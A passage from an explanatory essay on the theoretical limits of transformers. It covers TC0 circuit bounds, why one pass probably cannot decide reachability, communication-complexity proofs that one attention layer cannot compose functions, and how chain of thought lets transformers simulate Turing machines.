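Attention also requires two sums of N terms, one over exp(s_j) and one over the weighted values, which is why the circuit needs majority gates. As in the circuit for parity, a padded majority gate can test whether at least k of its inputs are 1. The gate can add numbers instead of counting bits if a bit worth 4 feeds into it four times, a bit worth 2 feeds into it twice, and so on.

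For example, 5, 3 and 6 are 101, 011 and 110 in binary. Connected in this way, they give a gate 21 inputs, of which 14 are 1s. The test for "at least 14" therefore succeeds and the test for "at least 15" fails, so the sum is 14. OR gates over the possible totals then produce the sum's binary digits. A number with c·log₂ N bits needs fewer than N^c connections, so N of them need fewer than N^(c+1), which is polynomial in N. Floating-point numbers can differ enormously in scale, so adding them takes a more complex circuit, but that circuit also has constant depth.

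Each layer consists of copies of these circuits, side by side for all positions. If a layer's circuit had a depth of 40, a 28-layer network would have a depth of 1,120, regardless of the prompt's length. The whole circuit has polynomial size and constant depth, so whatever the network computes in one pass is in TC0.

The argument no longer holds if the number of layers grows with the input, because the circuit's depth then grows too. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its vectors lengthen polynomially with the input, or if the prompt contains polynomially many blank padding tokens. Both changes add many operations to the pass, but TC0 circuits may have any polynomial number of gates, so the proof doesn't rely on a limit on operations such as N²·d.

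### Matrix products need little depth

The same circuits can multiply matrices of whole numbers. For two n × n matrices, one set of circuits computes all n³ products of entries at once, and a second set adds them in groups of n, one group for each entry of the answer. The depth is that of one product followed by one sum, whatever the size of the matrices. Entries with many digits need larger circuits, but TC0 can also multiply long numbers and add long lists of them. Integer matrix multiplication is therefore in TC0, so the depth limit doesn't exclude it.

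A single pass yields only one token, so it can't print a whole matrix. But it might answer a yes-or-no question that depends on the whole product, such as whether a third matrix C is equal to A times B. A TC0 circuit can compute every entry in parallel and compare it with C. (An ordinary computer can check a product with far fewer operations if it is allowed to pick random numbers.)

### Shortest paths need more

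An algorithm that finds shortest paths can also decide reachability, which is whether any route leads from one point to another along one-way streets. If every street has a length of 1, the distance between the two points is finite when a route exists and infinite when none does.

Checking reachability takes much less work than multiplying two matrices by the schoolbook method. A program can mark the starting point, then mark every point that a street leads to from there, and repeat this from each newly marked point. It looks at each entry of the n-by-n table of streets at most once, so it makes at most n² lookups, or about one for each token of the prompt. But it may have to follow a chain of n − 1 streets, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

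A cleverer method might avoid the long chain. But if it had constant depth, it would also solve many other problems, because reachability is NL-complete, which means that a simple translation turns every problem in NL into a question about reachability.

A machine that can guess and has about log n bits of memory has only polynomially many states, each consisting of the contents of its memory and its place in the input. These states form the points of a graph, with an arrow from one state to another if the machine can move between them in one step. The machine can answer yes exactly when the arrows lead from its starting state to an accepting one. Constant-depth circuits can work out where the arrows go, since each arrow depends on only a few bits. If TC0 contained reachability, it would therefore contain all of NL, and the two classes would be equal.

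One pass of a fixed-depth transformer cannot decide reachability or find shortest paths in networks of every size unless TC0 = NL. If every link in the network is two-way, the condition for reachability is TC0 = L.

The table compares the tasks for n = 100, with d = 3,072 and one token per table entry.

| Task | Tokens (N) | Operations by a simple method | N²·d | Can one pass do it at every size? |
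|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices | 20,000 | 1,000,000 multiplications | 1.2 trillion | TC0 does not exclude it |
| Find all shortest paths | 10,000 | 1,000,000 checks | 307 billion | Only if TC0 = NL |
| Decide reachability | 10,000 | 10,000 lookups | 307 billion | Only if TC0 = NL |

All three tasks fall well within the Sikkas' threshold, but a single pass probably can't do the one that needs the least computation.

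### A task in TC0 may still be out of reach

The proof turns transformers into TC0 circuits, but not the reverse. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the input. In a real model the vector length d is the same for every prompt, so some TC0 tasks may be beyond it. Researchers have proved that such a gap exists for unique hard attention, since no transformer of this type can solve certain problems in AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal say it is unclear whether a transformer, even with logarithmically many layers, can compute the product of matrices whose size grows with the input or whose entries are arbitrary whole numbers.

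A single entry of the product is easier. Suppose that a prompt names a row i, a column j and a number t, then lists A and B with one digit per entry, and asks whether entry (i, j) of the product is greater than t. At each position in column j of B, an attention layer can copy the matching entry from row i of A. The feed-forward part can multiply the two digits, since there are only 100 cases. The last position then averages the products and compares the result with t, scaled in the same way, much as in the construction for majority. (The network also has to work out each entry's row and column from its place in the prompt. This takes division with remainder, for which Merrill and Sabharwal give a seven-layer construction.)

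This method fails if the question comes after the matrices. In a model that generates text, the computation at B's positions cannot use anything later in the prompt, so it cannot depend on which row of A is needed. Another method might work, but the task's membership in TC0 doesn't provide one. Nor does it show that a trained model has learned the method.

### How far the limit binds real models

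Since users only submit networks up to some size, Merrill and Sabharwal ask how many layers are enough for a given size n. They find that the number only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

Their construction doubles the maximum route length in each round instead of following a route one street at a time. It starts from a record of which points are at most one street apart. The first round finds routes of at most two streets from i to j by joining a route of at most one street from i to some point k with another from k to j. The second round joins these into routes of at most four streets, and so on. Seven rounds are therefore enough for 128 points.

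The prompt consists of the n² entries of the street table, followed by n³ padding tokens and then the two points being asked about. Each padding token stands for a triple (i, k, j). In each round, one layer copies the current results for (i, k) and (k, j) to the padding token, which records whether both are true. In the next layer, the token for (i, j) averages over its n padding tokens to determine whether both are true for any intermediate point k. With 17 layers to prepare the data and one to read off the answer, the total is 2·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, or 32 layers for 128 points. With 80 layers, as in the larger Llama 3.1 model that Merrill and Sabharwal mention, the construction handles 2.1 billion points.

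They call the second limit "practically unbounded", which is true of the layers but not of the padding. Even 128 points require 2.1 million tokens, and 2.1 billion points would require about 10²⁸. A window of 256,000 tokens has room for 63 points, for which 30 layers are enough, so a 32-layer network would run out of context long before layers. The construction also mixes masked attention heads with heads that can use the whole input, whereas models that generate text have only masked heads. The construction shows that the TC0 bound doesn't force a failure at these sizes, but not that an ordinary chatbot could succeed.

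*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) had already shown that a transformer with logarithmically many layers can determine whether a network of two-way streets is connected, using vectors whose length grows as a small power of the input length. The paper shows that graph neural networks that pass messages only along the network's own connections need far more layers. Attention can combine information from any two positions, however far apart the points are in the network.

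The doubling trick also works for lists of shuffles. A network can merge neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then merge the pairs, and continue until a single shuffle remains. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for this takes 4·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, so 29 layers are enough for 64 shuffles and 77 for 262,144. (The limits they quote for 32 and 80 layers are somewhat higher, because they leave out the rounding.)

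They also tested whether transformers learn such solutions for shuffles in training. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 shuffles of five objects, and measured how far into a list each model stayed at least 95% accurate. In the best runs, every 4.8 additional layers doubled that distance, close to the four layers per doubling in the construction. The fitted line gives about 23 shuffles for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. They then kept 6 layers and varied the length of the vectors from 128 to 1,024. Each doubling of the vector length added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a 6-layer model would need vectors with more than 500 trillion entries to match the 24-layer one. This extrapolation is extreme and rests on only four widths, but it agrees with the theorem that extra width doesn't take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0.

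There is less evidence about what models learn to do with networks of points. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one experiment in which leading LLMs were almost perfect on small networks, and another in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the networks grew. This pattern is compatible with the depth limit, but it could equally be a failure of training, since the TC0 bound doesn't specify a size at which any particular model has to fail.

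Merrill and Sabharwal point out that logarithmic depth is not enough for the hardest problems in P, such as computing a given circuit's output, unless P equals NC. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth bounded by a power of log n. Logarithmically many chain-of-thought steps can't replace the extra layers, because a fixed-depth transformer with that many steps can still only solve problems in TC0.

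### The assumption in December 2026

The limits on reachability and on shuffles assume that TC0 differs from NL and from NC1. As far as is publicly known in early December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted either assumption, and nobody has separated TC0 from P. (Unconditional limits do exist for a single attention layer.)

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October, and none of the titles describes such a separation. The result closest in subject, a proof that L equals its randomised version, leaves the question open. OpenAI has since released a version of that proof for the proof checker Lean, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026).

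November's proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle the matter either. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that the counterpart for ordinary circuits would be a theorem that polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)² cannot count the solutions of NP problems. The algebraic proof does not imply that theorem. Even if it did, the theorem would concern problems that theorists believe are much harder than anything in NL, so reachability could still have constant-depth circuits.

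OpenAI also refuted another popular conjecture that autumn, the exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists some results that depended on it, including that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time. That result has lost its premise, as the limit on reachability would if TC0 turned out to equal NL.

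There is some reason to think this assumption is safer than the ones that failed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed various conjectures. His argument for P ≠ NP went beyond the fact that many people had failed to find a fast algorithm, because if one NP-complete problem were in P, every problem in NP would be. He regretted having no comparable argument for the shortest-path conjecture or the exponential-time hypothesis. There is a comparable argument for TC0 ≠ NL. Reachability is NL-complete, so a constant-depth circuit for it would give constant-depth circuits for everything in NL, whereas the new shortest-path algorithm lowered an exponent by 0.0005. This makes TC0 ≠ NL more plausible but doesn't prove it.

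## Composing functions: an earlier proof about hallucination

More than a year before Sikka and Sikka posted their paper, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for the "root causes" of hallucination in the transformer's design. In one of their examples, taken from another paper on hallucination, a prompt stated that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771, but an LLM still gave the wrong birthday for Chopin's father.

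Peng and colleagues prove that a single attention layer can't reliably combine two facts in this way if the prompt lists enough of them. Their proof concerns a specific, ordinary task and doesn't rely on any conjecture. But two layers are enough to do the task, and real LLMs have dozens.

### Two lookups in a family tree

Suppose a prompt has three parts. The first lists the mothers of n children, with entries such as "Ann's mother is Helen". The second lists the mothers of n women, including everyone named as a mother in the first part, with entries such as "Helen's mother is Ruth". The third asks who Ann's grandmother is. A person would look up Ann in the first list, find Helen, and then look up Helen in the second.

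Each list defines a function, which is a rule that gives one output for every input. Function composition means applying one function to the output of another. If g(x) is the mother of child x and f(y) is the mother of woman y, then f(g(x)) is the maternal grandmother of x.

Attention can easily do one lookup. If each fact takes one token, the query at "Ann" can match the key of the fact about Ann, and the layer then copies "Helen" to the position of "Ann". But a layer computes all its queries before any lookup returns a result, so the query used at that position to search the second list can't depend on Helen.

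### Three people and a short message

Peng and colleagues turn this difficulty into a proof using communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange when each holds only part of the input. Their version has three people with unlimited computing power. Grace has the first list, Faye has the second, and Xavier has the question and must answer it. Faye and Grace know which child the question is about, but they can send messages only to Xavier.

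Grace just sends "Helen". Faye doesn't know who Ann's mother is, so her message has to let Xavier look up the mother of any of the n women. Each woman could have any of n mothers, which makes n^n possible lists, and it takes log₂(n^n) = n·log₂ n bits to tell them all apart. If Faye always sends fewer bits, at least two lists lead to the same message. Those lists give different mothers for at least one woman, and if that woman is Ann's mother, Xavier can't tell which answer is right. With n = 4, for example, there are 256 possible lists but only 128 seven-bit messages.

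The three people could also find the answer by running an attention layer together. For each head, the result at "Ann" is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. Both sums split into a part from Faye's list, a part from Grace's list and a part from the question. Faye and Grace can each compute their own parts and send them to Xavier, who adds up the parts of each sum, divides, and finishes the layer's computation. Xavier would therefore always name the right grandmother if the layer's output were always correct.

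Let H be the number of heads, d_h the number of entries in the vector that each head returns, and p the number of bits used for each number. For every head, Faye sends d_h sums of weighted values and one sum of weights. Her message therefore has H·(d_h + 1)·p bits, however long her list is. This gives the theorem: one attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions on n inputs if

H·(d_h + 1)·p < n·log₂ n.

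A layer with 96 heads, 128 entries per head and 16-bit numbers can pass on 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The right-hand side exceeds this once n reaches about 14,350. At seven tokens per fact, two lists of that length take about 200,000 tokens, which would fit in a 256,000-token context window.

The theorem also gives a minimum error rate. If Faye's message is R bits too short, and the lists and the question are random, the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n·log₂ n). For n = 20,000, the layer above must be wrong at least 10% of the time. This is a lenient minimum. Faye could use that many bits to send most of her list in an efficient code and keep the error rate to about 31%, but a real layer has to send weighted sums, which Peng and colleagues consider a very poor code.

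Unlike most limits based on TC0, the argument needs no conjecture, because it only counts possible lists and possible messages.

### What a second layer changes

After the first layer, the vector at "Ann" contains "Helen", so in the second layer its query can search for Helen. Faye now knows which woman matters and needs to send only one name, which takes about 14 bits instead of more than 198,000. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) states that a two-layer transformer can solve the task.

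Peng and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that these results "break down for multiple layers". They are less careful in their introduction, where they say that LLMs should be able to compose functions reliably and that the paper proves LLMs cannot, although the theorem covers only a single layer.

For transformers with any fixed number of layers, they give a conditional result instead. A machine can run such a transformer with about log N bits of memory by recomputing values from earlier layers as needed instead of storing them. So unless L = NL, no such transformer can decide reachability at every size. The same holds for 2-SAT, the problem of whether a logical formula with two terms in each clause can be true. Such a transformer also can't compute the output of circuits of every size unless L = P.

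Before 21 January 2024, they also gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard six short puzzles about places, ages and relatives. In one, Alice is Bob's younger sister, Bob is Tim's elder brother, and the question is whether Alice is younger than Tim. All three models said yes, though she could be older. Of the 18 answers in the paper, 17 are wrong. The theorem can't explain these errors, because each puzzle contained only two or three facts, and the models had many layers and were allowed to reason step by step.

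A theory can predict a failure correctly and still be wrong about its cause, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They tested seven general theories of what transformers can do in one pass against the performance of small transformers and LLMs. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. But on parity, for example, the small transformers failed to fit even their training data, which suggests a problem with training rather than the limits on expressivity that several of the theories assume.

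### Longer chains of lookups

Chain of thought lets even a one-layer transformer solve the grandmother problem. Once the model has written "Helen", the next pass can start from that token and search the second list. Peng and colleagues therefore ask how many steps a one-layer transformer needs to apply a function K times in a row, as in f(f(f(x))).

They prove that, for a suitable K, the number of steps must be at least proportional to √(n/(H·d_h·p)). The proof again models the transformer as a conversation between Alice and Bob, who each hold half of a table. Every lookup in one half leads to an entry in the other. Alice and Bob can simulate one chain-of-thought step by sending each other H·(d_h + 1)·p bits. Earlier work on this "pointer chasing" problem showed that they must send vastly more bits if they have too few rounds. If a transformer could solve the problem in too few steps, Alice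 and Bob could simulate it and send fewer bits than that work showed they need.

Peng and colleagues present this as evidence that chain of thought needs far more tokens for long chains. But their proof sets K to one hundredth of the square root above, so the minimum number of steps is only proportional to K. The obvious method, writing down the result of each lookup, already takes K steps, so the theorem rules out only methods that take far fewer. The theorem also requires enormous tables. For the layer in the example, a chain of ten lookups would need a table with about 200 billion entries.

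Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, showed that a one-layer transformer with hard attention needs exactly t steps for t lookups. With one head, this holds whenever the table has more than 2t entries, so ten lookups in a table of 21 entries take ten steps. Extra heads don't help once the table is large enough, and neither do longer vectors or higher precision.

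### A proof for several layers

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional limit on text-generating transformers with more than one layer. The paper appeared in 2025 at FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Binghui Peng also co-wrote the earlier paper.

Their task is like tracing a family tree when the question specifies which parent to look up each time, as in "Ann's mother's father's mother". Each lookup depends on the person reached so far and the next word of the question. The formal version has a separate table z_ℓ for each step. The first step gives i₁ = z₁(i₀), and each later step gives i_(ℓ+1) = z_(ℓ+1)(w_ℓ, i_ℓ), where w_ℓ is the next instruction. Each instruction has far more than two possible values, and each table after the second is larger than the one before.

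The order of the prompt makes the task hard. The tables come first, beginning with the one for the last step, then the starting value i₀, then the instructions. In a text-generating model, the positions that hold the tables get no information from the instructions, and there are too many possible instructions to work out combined results for all of them in advance. In a transformer without masking, those positions can use the instructions to combine neighbouring steps in pairs, so about log L layers are enough for L steps.

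The proof extends the conversation between Faye, Grace and Xavier. A different person holds each table, and two others hold the starting value and the instructions. Each layer is one round of conversation. In every round, people later in the prompt tell those before them everything they know. The earlier people reply with a limited number of bits per token and then forget what they were told. Chen and colleagues build, round by round, a large set of possible tables that would all have led to the same replies. After L rounds, the set still contains two versions of the final table that require different answers. The last position has received the same information in both cases, so its answer must be wrong in at least one.

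The result is that a transformer with L layers cannot solve the L-step task if

H·d_h·p ≤ N^(1/16^L).

Theorists call the product on the left the width, and in most models it is the number of bits in one token's vector. For any fixed L, the width therefore has to grow as a power of the prompt length N. With one more layer, a width that grows only as a power of log N is enough.

The theorem can't predict how real models behave. For a transformer with two layers, each 196,608 bits wide like the one in the earlier example, the condition holds only when the prompt has at least about 10^1,355 tokens. The parameters used inside the proof would lower this to about 10^728. The theorem is important because it proves that making up for a missing layer takes a large increase in width, which earlier work on multi-layer transformers could show only by assuming a conjecture.

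It also proves that chain of thought increases what a transformer can do. A single layer that writes out L intermediate results can solve the L-step task with a width that grows as a power of log N, whereas L layers without chain of thought need a width that grows as a power of N. Previous proofs of such an advantage relied on assumptions, such as that P is not contained in TC0.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

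Both communication arguments assume that the network stores numbers with limited precision. Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed this assumption for one layer, proving that even with infinitely precise numbers, it cannot compose two functions on large domains unless its vectors, number of heads or feed-forward network also grow. They also designed Strassen attention, which scores tokens in groups of three instead of two and can compose two functions in one layer. *Poly-attention* (2026) shows that a layer of Strassen attention needs almost n heads to compose three functions, and describes another mechanism that can compose any fixed number of functions with a single head. The one-layer limit is therefore a consequence of how standard attention works.

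Linear attention takes less computation than standard attention because it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Models such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear combine the two. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) adapted the proof by Chen and colleagues to these hybrids. Three standard layers of small width are enough for the two-step task, but one standard layer followed by 4,096 linear ones is not. Ye and colleagues caution that the task is theoretical and that the practical implications still need testing.

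Depth matters similarly for searching a network. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a single layer needs a width of order n² to choose the next point in a depth-first search of a dense network with n points, while two layers need about n·log n.

These limits do not necessarily apply to every task with several stages. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026), which proves composition limits for another type of network, explains why. Any step-by-step computation can be described as a composition of functions, but writing those functions out as tables may make the input exponentially longer. A limit proved for the tables then does not establish a limit for the original, much shorter prompt.

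### Comparison with the Sikkas

| | Sikka and Sikka | Peng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof limits | Operations in one pass | Bits that one attention layer can pass on | Width of a transformer with L layers |
| Specific task proved hard | None | Composing two functions | Composing L functions with instructions at the end |
| Conjecture needed | No | No for one layer, yes for several | No |
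| Extra steps | Informal remarks | Number of steps must grow with the number of lookups | L steps are enough for one layer |

The Sikkas cite neither paper. The limit on composition does not follow from their threshold, because the task takes only two lookups. For the 200,000-token prompt above, with 96 heads of 128 entries each, N²·d allows about 500 trillion operations. A single layer still fails, because the information about Ann's mother is not available in time for the second lookup.

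The difference matters most for reasoning models. The Sikkas give two reasons for doubting that extra tokens help, one of which is that each pass still performs the same basic operation. Composition is a counterexample. Each pass of a one-layer model is as limited as before, but the model can solve the task if it writes down the intermediate results.

The hierarchy theorem the Sikkas rely on can give a real limit if one counts steps instead of operations in a single pass. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) uses it to prove that transformers allowed n^1.01 steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to n.

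## Simulating a computer step by step with chain of thought

A one-layer transformer can find Ann's grandmother if it first writes down the name of Ann's mother. With no limit on how many intermediate results it can write, a transformer can in theory run any computer program, because programs consist of very simple steps and one forward pass has more than enough capacity for each of them.

### The first results

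A system is Turing-complete if it can compute everything a Turing machine can. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved that the transformer is Turing-complete. The network in the proof has a fixed number of weights and no outside memory. It produces outputs one at a time and reads them back, so the growing list of outputs serves as its memory.

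The proof assumes hard attention, exact rational numbers and information about the position of each symbol. Without positions, the network gives the same answer for any two inputs that contain the symbols in the same proportions, such as ab and aabb, so it cannot determine whether the number of a's is even. The network reads back a whole vector of exact numbers, which can hold any amount of information, whereas an LLM reads back a token, which holds about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens.

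Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied school mathematics instead of arbitrary programs. One of their tasks is to evaluate an expression modulo a prime number p, which means that only the remainder after division by p counts. With p = 7, a written solution might be:

3 × (2 + 4) − 5 = 3 × 6 − 5 = 4 − 5 = 6

The transformer writes each new expression by carrying out one operation and copying the rest. Feng and colleagues prove that five layers, with five heads each and vectors of fixed length, are enough to write such solutions for expressions up to any chosen maximum length, though the weights may depend on that maximum. But unless TC0 = NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can evaluate every expression correctly in one pass, even if the length of its vectors grows polynomially with the length of the input. The same contrast holds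 for systems of linear equations, where four layers are enough to write out the usual method of eliminating variables one at a time.

As with lists of shuffles, the obstacle is depth, not the amount of work. Each token a model generates becomes an input to its next pass, so the longest chain of dependent operations grows with each pass.

Feng and colleagues extend the result to dynamic programming, a family of algorithms that solve a problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller problems. For example, to find the fewest edits that turn one word into another, a program computes each entry from three neighbouring entries. A model can write the table one entry at a time, and each entry is easy to compute once its neighbours are written.

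### Four steps of a Turing machine

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed how a text-generating transformer can simulate any Turing machine, using one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that stands over one cell, and a state from a fixed list. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. A table of rules then determines which symbol it writes there, which way the head moves and what the next state is.

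Each token records only the new state, the symbol written and the head's move, not the whole tape. The model can compute what any cell contains from these records, much as a chess player can work out a position from a list of moves.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use the example of a machine that replaces ab with cb. Suppose such a machine starts on the first cell of aab, in a state called "search", and has three rules:

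- In "search", on reading a, write a, move right and remain in "search".
- In "search", on reading b, write b, move left and switch to "replace".
- In "replace", on reading a, write c, stay in place and halt.

| Step | Sum of past moves | Cell | Where the model finds the symbol | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Prompt | a | search, a, +1 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | Prompt | a | search, a, +1 |
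| 3 | +2 | 3 | Prompt | b | replace, b, −1 |
| 4 | +1 | 2 | Record of step 2 | a | halt, c, 0 |

In the first three steps the head is on a new cell, so the model takes the symbol from the prompt. At step 4 the past moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which puts the head on cell 2 again. The head last visited that cell at step 2, when it wrote a. The machine is in "replace", so the third rule applies and the tape ends up as acb. If the machine later came back to cell 2, the model would have to use the record from step 4, not the one from step 2.

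### How one pass computes a step

To produce the token for step 4, the network has to add up the past moves, find the last visit to the same cell, read the symbol recorded there and apply the rule.

Attention computes averages rather than sums. If all tokens so far get equal weight and the prompt's tokens count as moves of zero, the network obtains the sum of the moves divided by the number of tokens. The prompt for aab has four tokens, including a start marker, so the average is 1/5 before step 2 and 1/7 before step 4, although the head is on cell 2 both times.

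Merrill and Sabharwal remove the denominator with what they call the layer-norm hash. The network first computes 1/m, where m is the number of tokens, by averaging a value that is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else. If the moves add up to h, the network now has h/m and 1/m. It forms the vector (h/m, 1/m, −h/m, −1/m), which layer normalisation rescales to length 1. The vectors for steps 2 and 4 both become (½, ½, −½, −½). In general, the dot product of two rescaled vectors is 1 if they represent the same cell and less than 1 if they don't.

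At step 4, the query for cell 2 scores 0.71 against the record of step 1, 1 against step 2 and 0.95 against step 3. Hard attention selects the highest score and retrieves the symbol a that step 2 wrote. If several steps have visited the cell, an extra term gives the latest one the highest score. The feed-forward part then looks up the state "replace" and the symbol a in a fixed-size table of rules to get the next token.

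These operations take the same number of layers however many steps the machine has run. The full construction handles several tapes at once, and after the machine halts, the model needs one more token for each symbol of the output.

The proof relies on averaged hard attention, with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. It also makes two smaller changes to the standard design. Layer normalisation can act on a selected part of a vector, and each position can attend only to earlier positions. If a position could attend to itself, the search for the last visit would return the current position.

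### From hard attention to softmax

Hard attention is the least realistic of these assumptions, and it is difficult to remove because the scores of neighbouring cells become almost equal on a long tape. If the head is 1,000 cells from its start, the right cell scores 1 and the next cell along scores only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ less. Hard attention still picks the right cell, but softmax would give both cells practically the same weight unless the network multiplied the scores by a number in the trillions.

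*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by simulating a counter machine instead. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers, and its rules can add to them, subtract from them and test whether they are zero. Given enough time, it can compute anything a Turing machine can. In the paper's construction, each token names the rule the machine has just applied, so the value of a counter depends only on how often each rule occurs in the text. Softmax attention can count tokens by averaging, so the network never has to pick out a particular earlier token.

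For example, a machine can use a counter to test whether a string has an even number of a's. The counter starts at the number of a's. Rule 1 subtracts 2 if the counter is above zero, and rule 2 accepts the string if the counter is exactly zero. For four a's, the model writes rule 1, rule 1, rule 2. For five, the counter goes from 5 to 3, 1 and −1. Neither rule then applies, so the model rejects the string.

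Counting alone loses the order of the letters, and Jiang and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can't recognise palindromes. They therefore add a term to the attention scores that depends on the positions of the two tokens being compared. The model then turns the input into numbers by writing filler tokens until the length of the text encodes the right number. A word of 20 letters takes more than two million tokens. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the number of tokens in the simulation grows exponentially with the number of Turing machine steps. The theorem therefore shows that softmax transformers can be Turing-complete, but not that they can run a program in a reasonable time.

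Brösamle and Eckstein found a softmax construction without this slowdown. It represents positions in binary, so the codes of any two cells differ in at least one bit and their scores stay well apart. The number of tokens is proportional to the machine's steps plus the length of the input, but the number of layers and the length of the vectors must grow with the logarithm of the time limit. The construction also still works with the coarse rounding of real models. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, it works for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Rounding can break the earlier constructions on short contexts, even with 32 bits.

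They also analyse models that periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary alone. If each summary contains the tape, the state and the head positions, the model can discard the earlier steps. The context then need only be as long as the part of the tape in use, up to a constant factor, however many steps the machine takes.

### What each number of steps adds

Let TIME(t) be the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in O(t) steps, and let CoT(t) be the set that a fixed-depth transformer can solve with t steps of chain of thought, where t may depend on the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

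TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(n² + t²),

where the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The first inclusion is the simulation: t tokens are enough for anything that takes t units of Turing machine time. The second comes from counting the transformer's work. It processes n + t tokens and compares each with at most n + t others, so a Turing machine can imitate it in about (n + t)² steps.

Kolaitis and Sengupta list what follows for chains of different lengths.

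| Steps of chain of thought | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve | Attention and precision assumed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax, logarithmic precision |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | Softmax, logarithmic precision |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that takes much more than n² time | Averaged hard attention, logarithmic precision |
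| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Averaged hard attention, logarithmic precision |
| Unlimited | Everything that any program can solve | Averaged hard attention with arbitrary precision, or softmax with logarithmic precision |

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model with about log n steps stays within L. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an argument that it stays within TC0. If every token is 0 or 1 and n = 1,024, there are only 1,024 possible chains of log₂ n = 10 tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the model would write and output its answer. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number is still polynomial in n, and the circuit's depth stays constant.

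With about n steps, a model can follow a list of n shuffles of five objects by writing the current arrangement after each shuffle. A single pass very probably can't do this for lists of every length. The same method works for any task that a program can do by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory.

If t is polynomial in n, then n² + t² is also polynomial, so both inclusions give P. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. If the number of steps is unlimited, the model has to end the computation itself by writing a special token, since nobody can work out in advance how long an arbitrary program will run.

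None of these inclusions depends on a conjecture. But with logarithmic precision, the claim that polynomially many steps solve more problems than one pass depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P. With constant precision, the claim holds unconditionally, because one pass is confined to AC0, which excludes parity, and Li and colleagues prove that a linear number of steps is enough to compute parity.

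Li and colleagues also prove that in T steps, a transformer can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can. Each token it writes is the output of one gate. Take a circuit in which gate 3 computes NOT x₁ and gate 4 computes x₂ AND gate 3. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3, reads this back and writes 1 for gate 4. The vector that encodes each position also holds the type of the next gate and the indices of its inputs, so each pass only has to fetch two bits and combine them. The circuit can have any depth, because once the model has written a bit, the next pass can use it from the first layer.

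This construction needs only constant precision and vectors of about log n entries. But its position vectors contain a different circuit for each input length, and the circuits don't all have to come from a single program. The Turing machine simulation doesn't have this weakness, because it uses the same program for every length.

### The Sikkas' first reason

Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape their theorem. The first is that the base operation has the same complexity however many tokens the model writes, and the computation required for a single step may itself be too complex. The second is that token budgets are too small. Whether they are depends on how many steps each task needs.

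The Sikkas' claim about the base operation is true, but it doesn't support their conclusion. In the Turing machine simulation, each pass is as limited as it would be without chain of thought, yet the passes together carry out the whole program, as a processor's clock cycles do.

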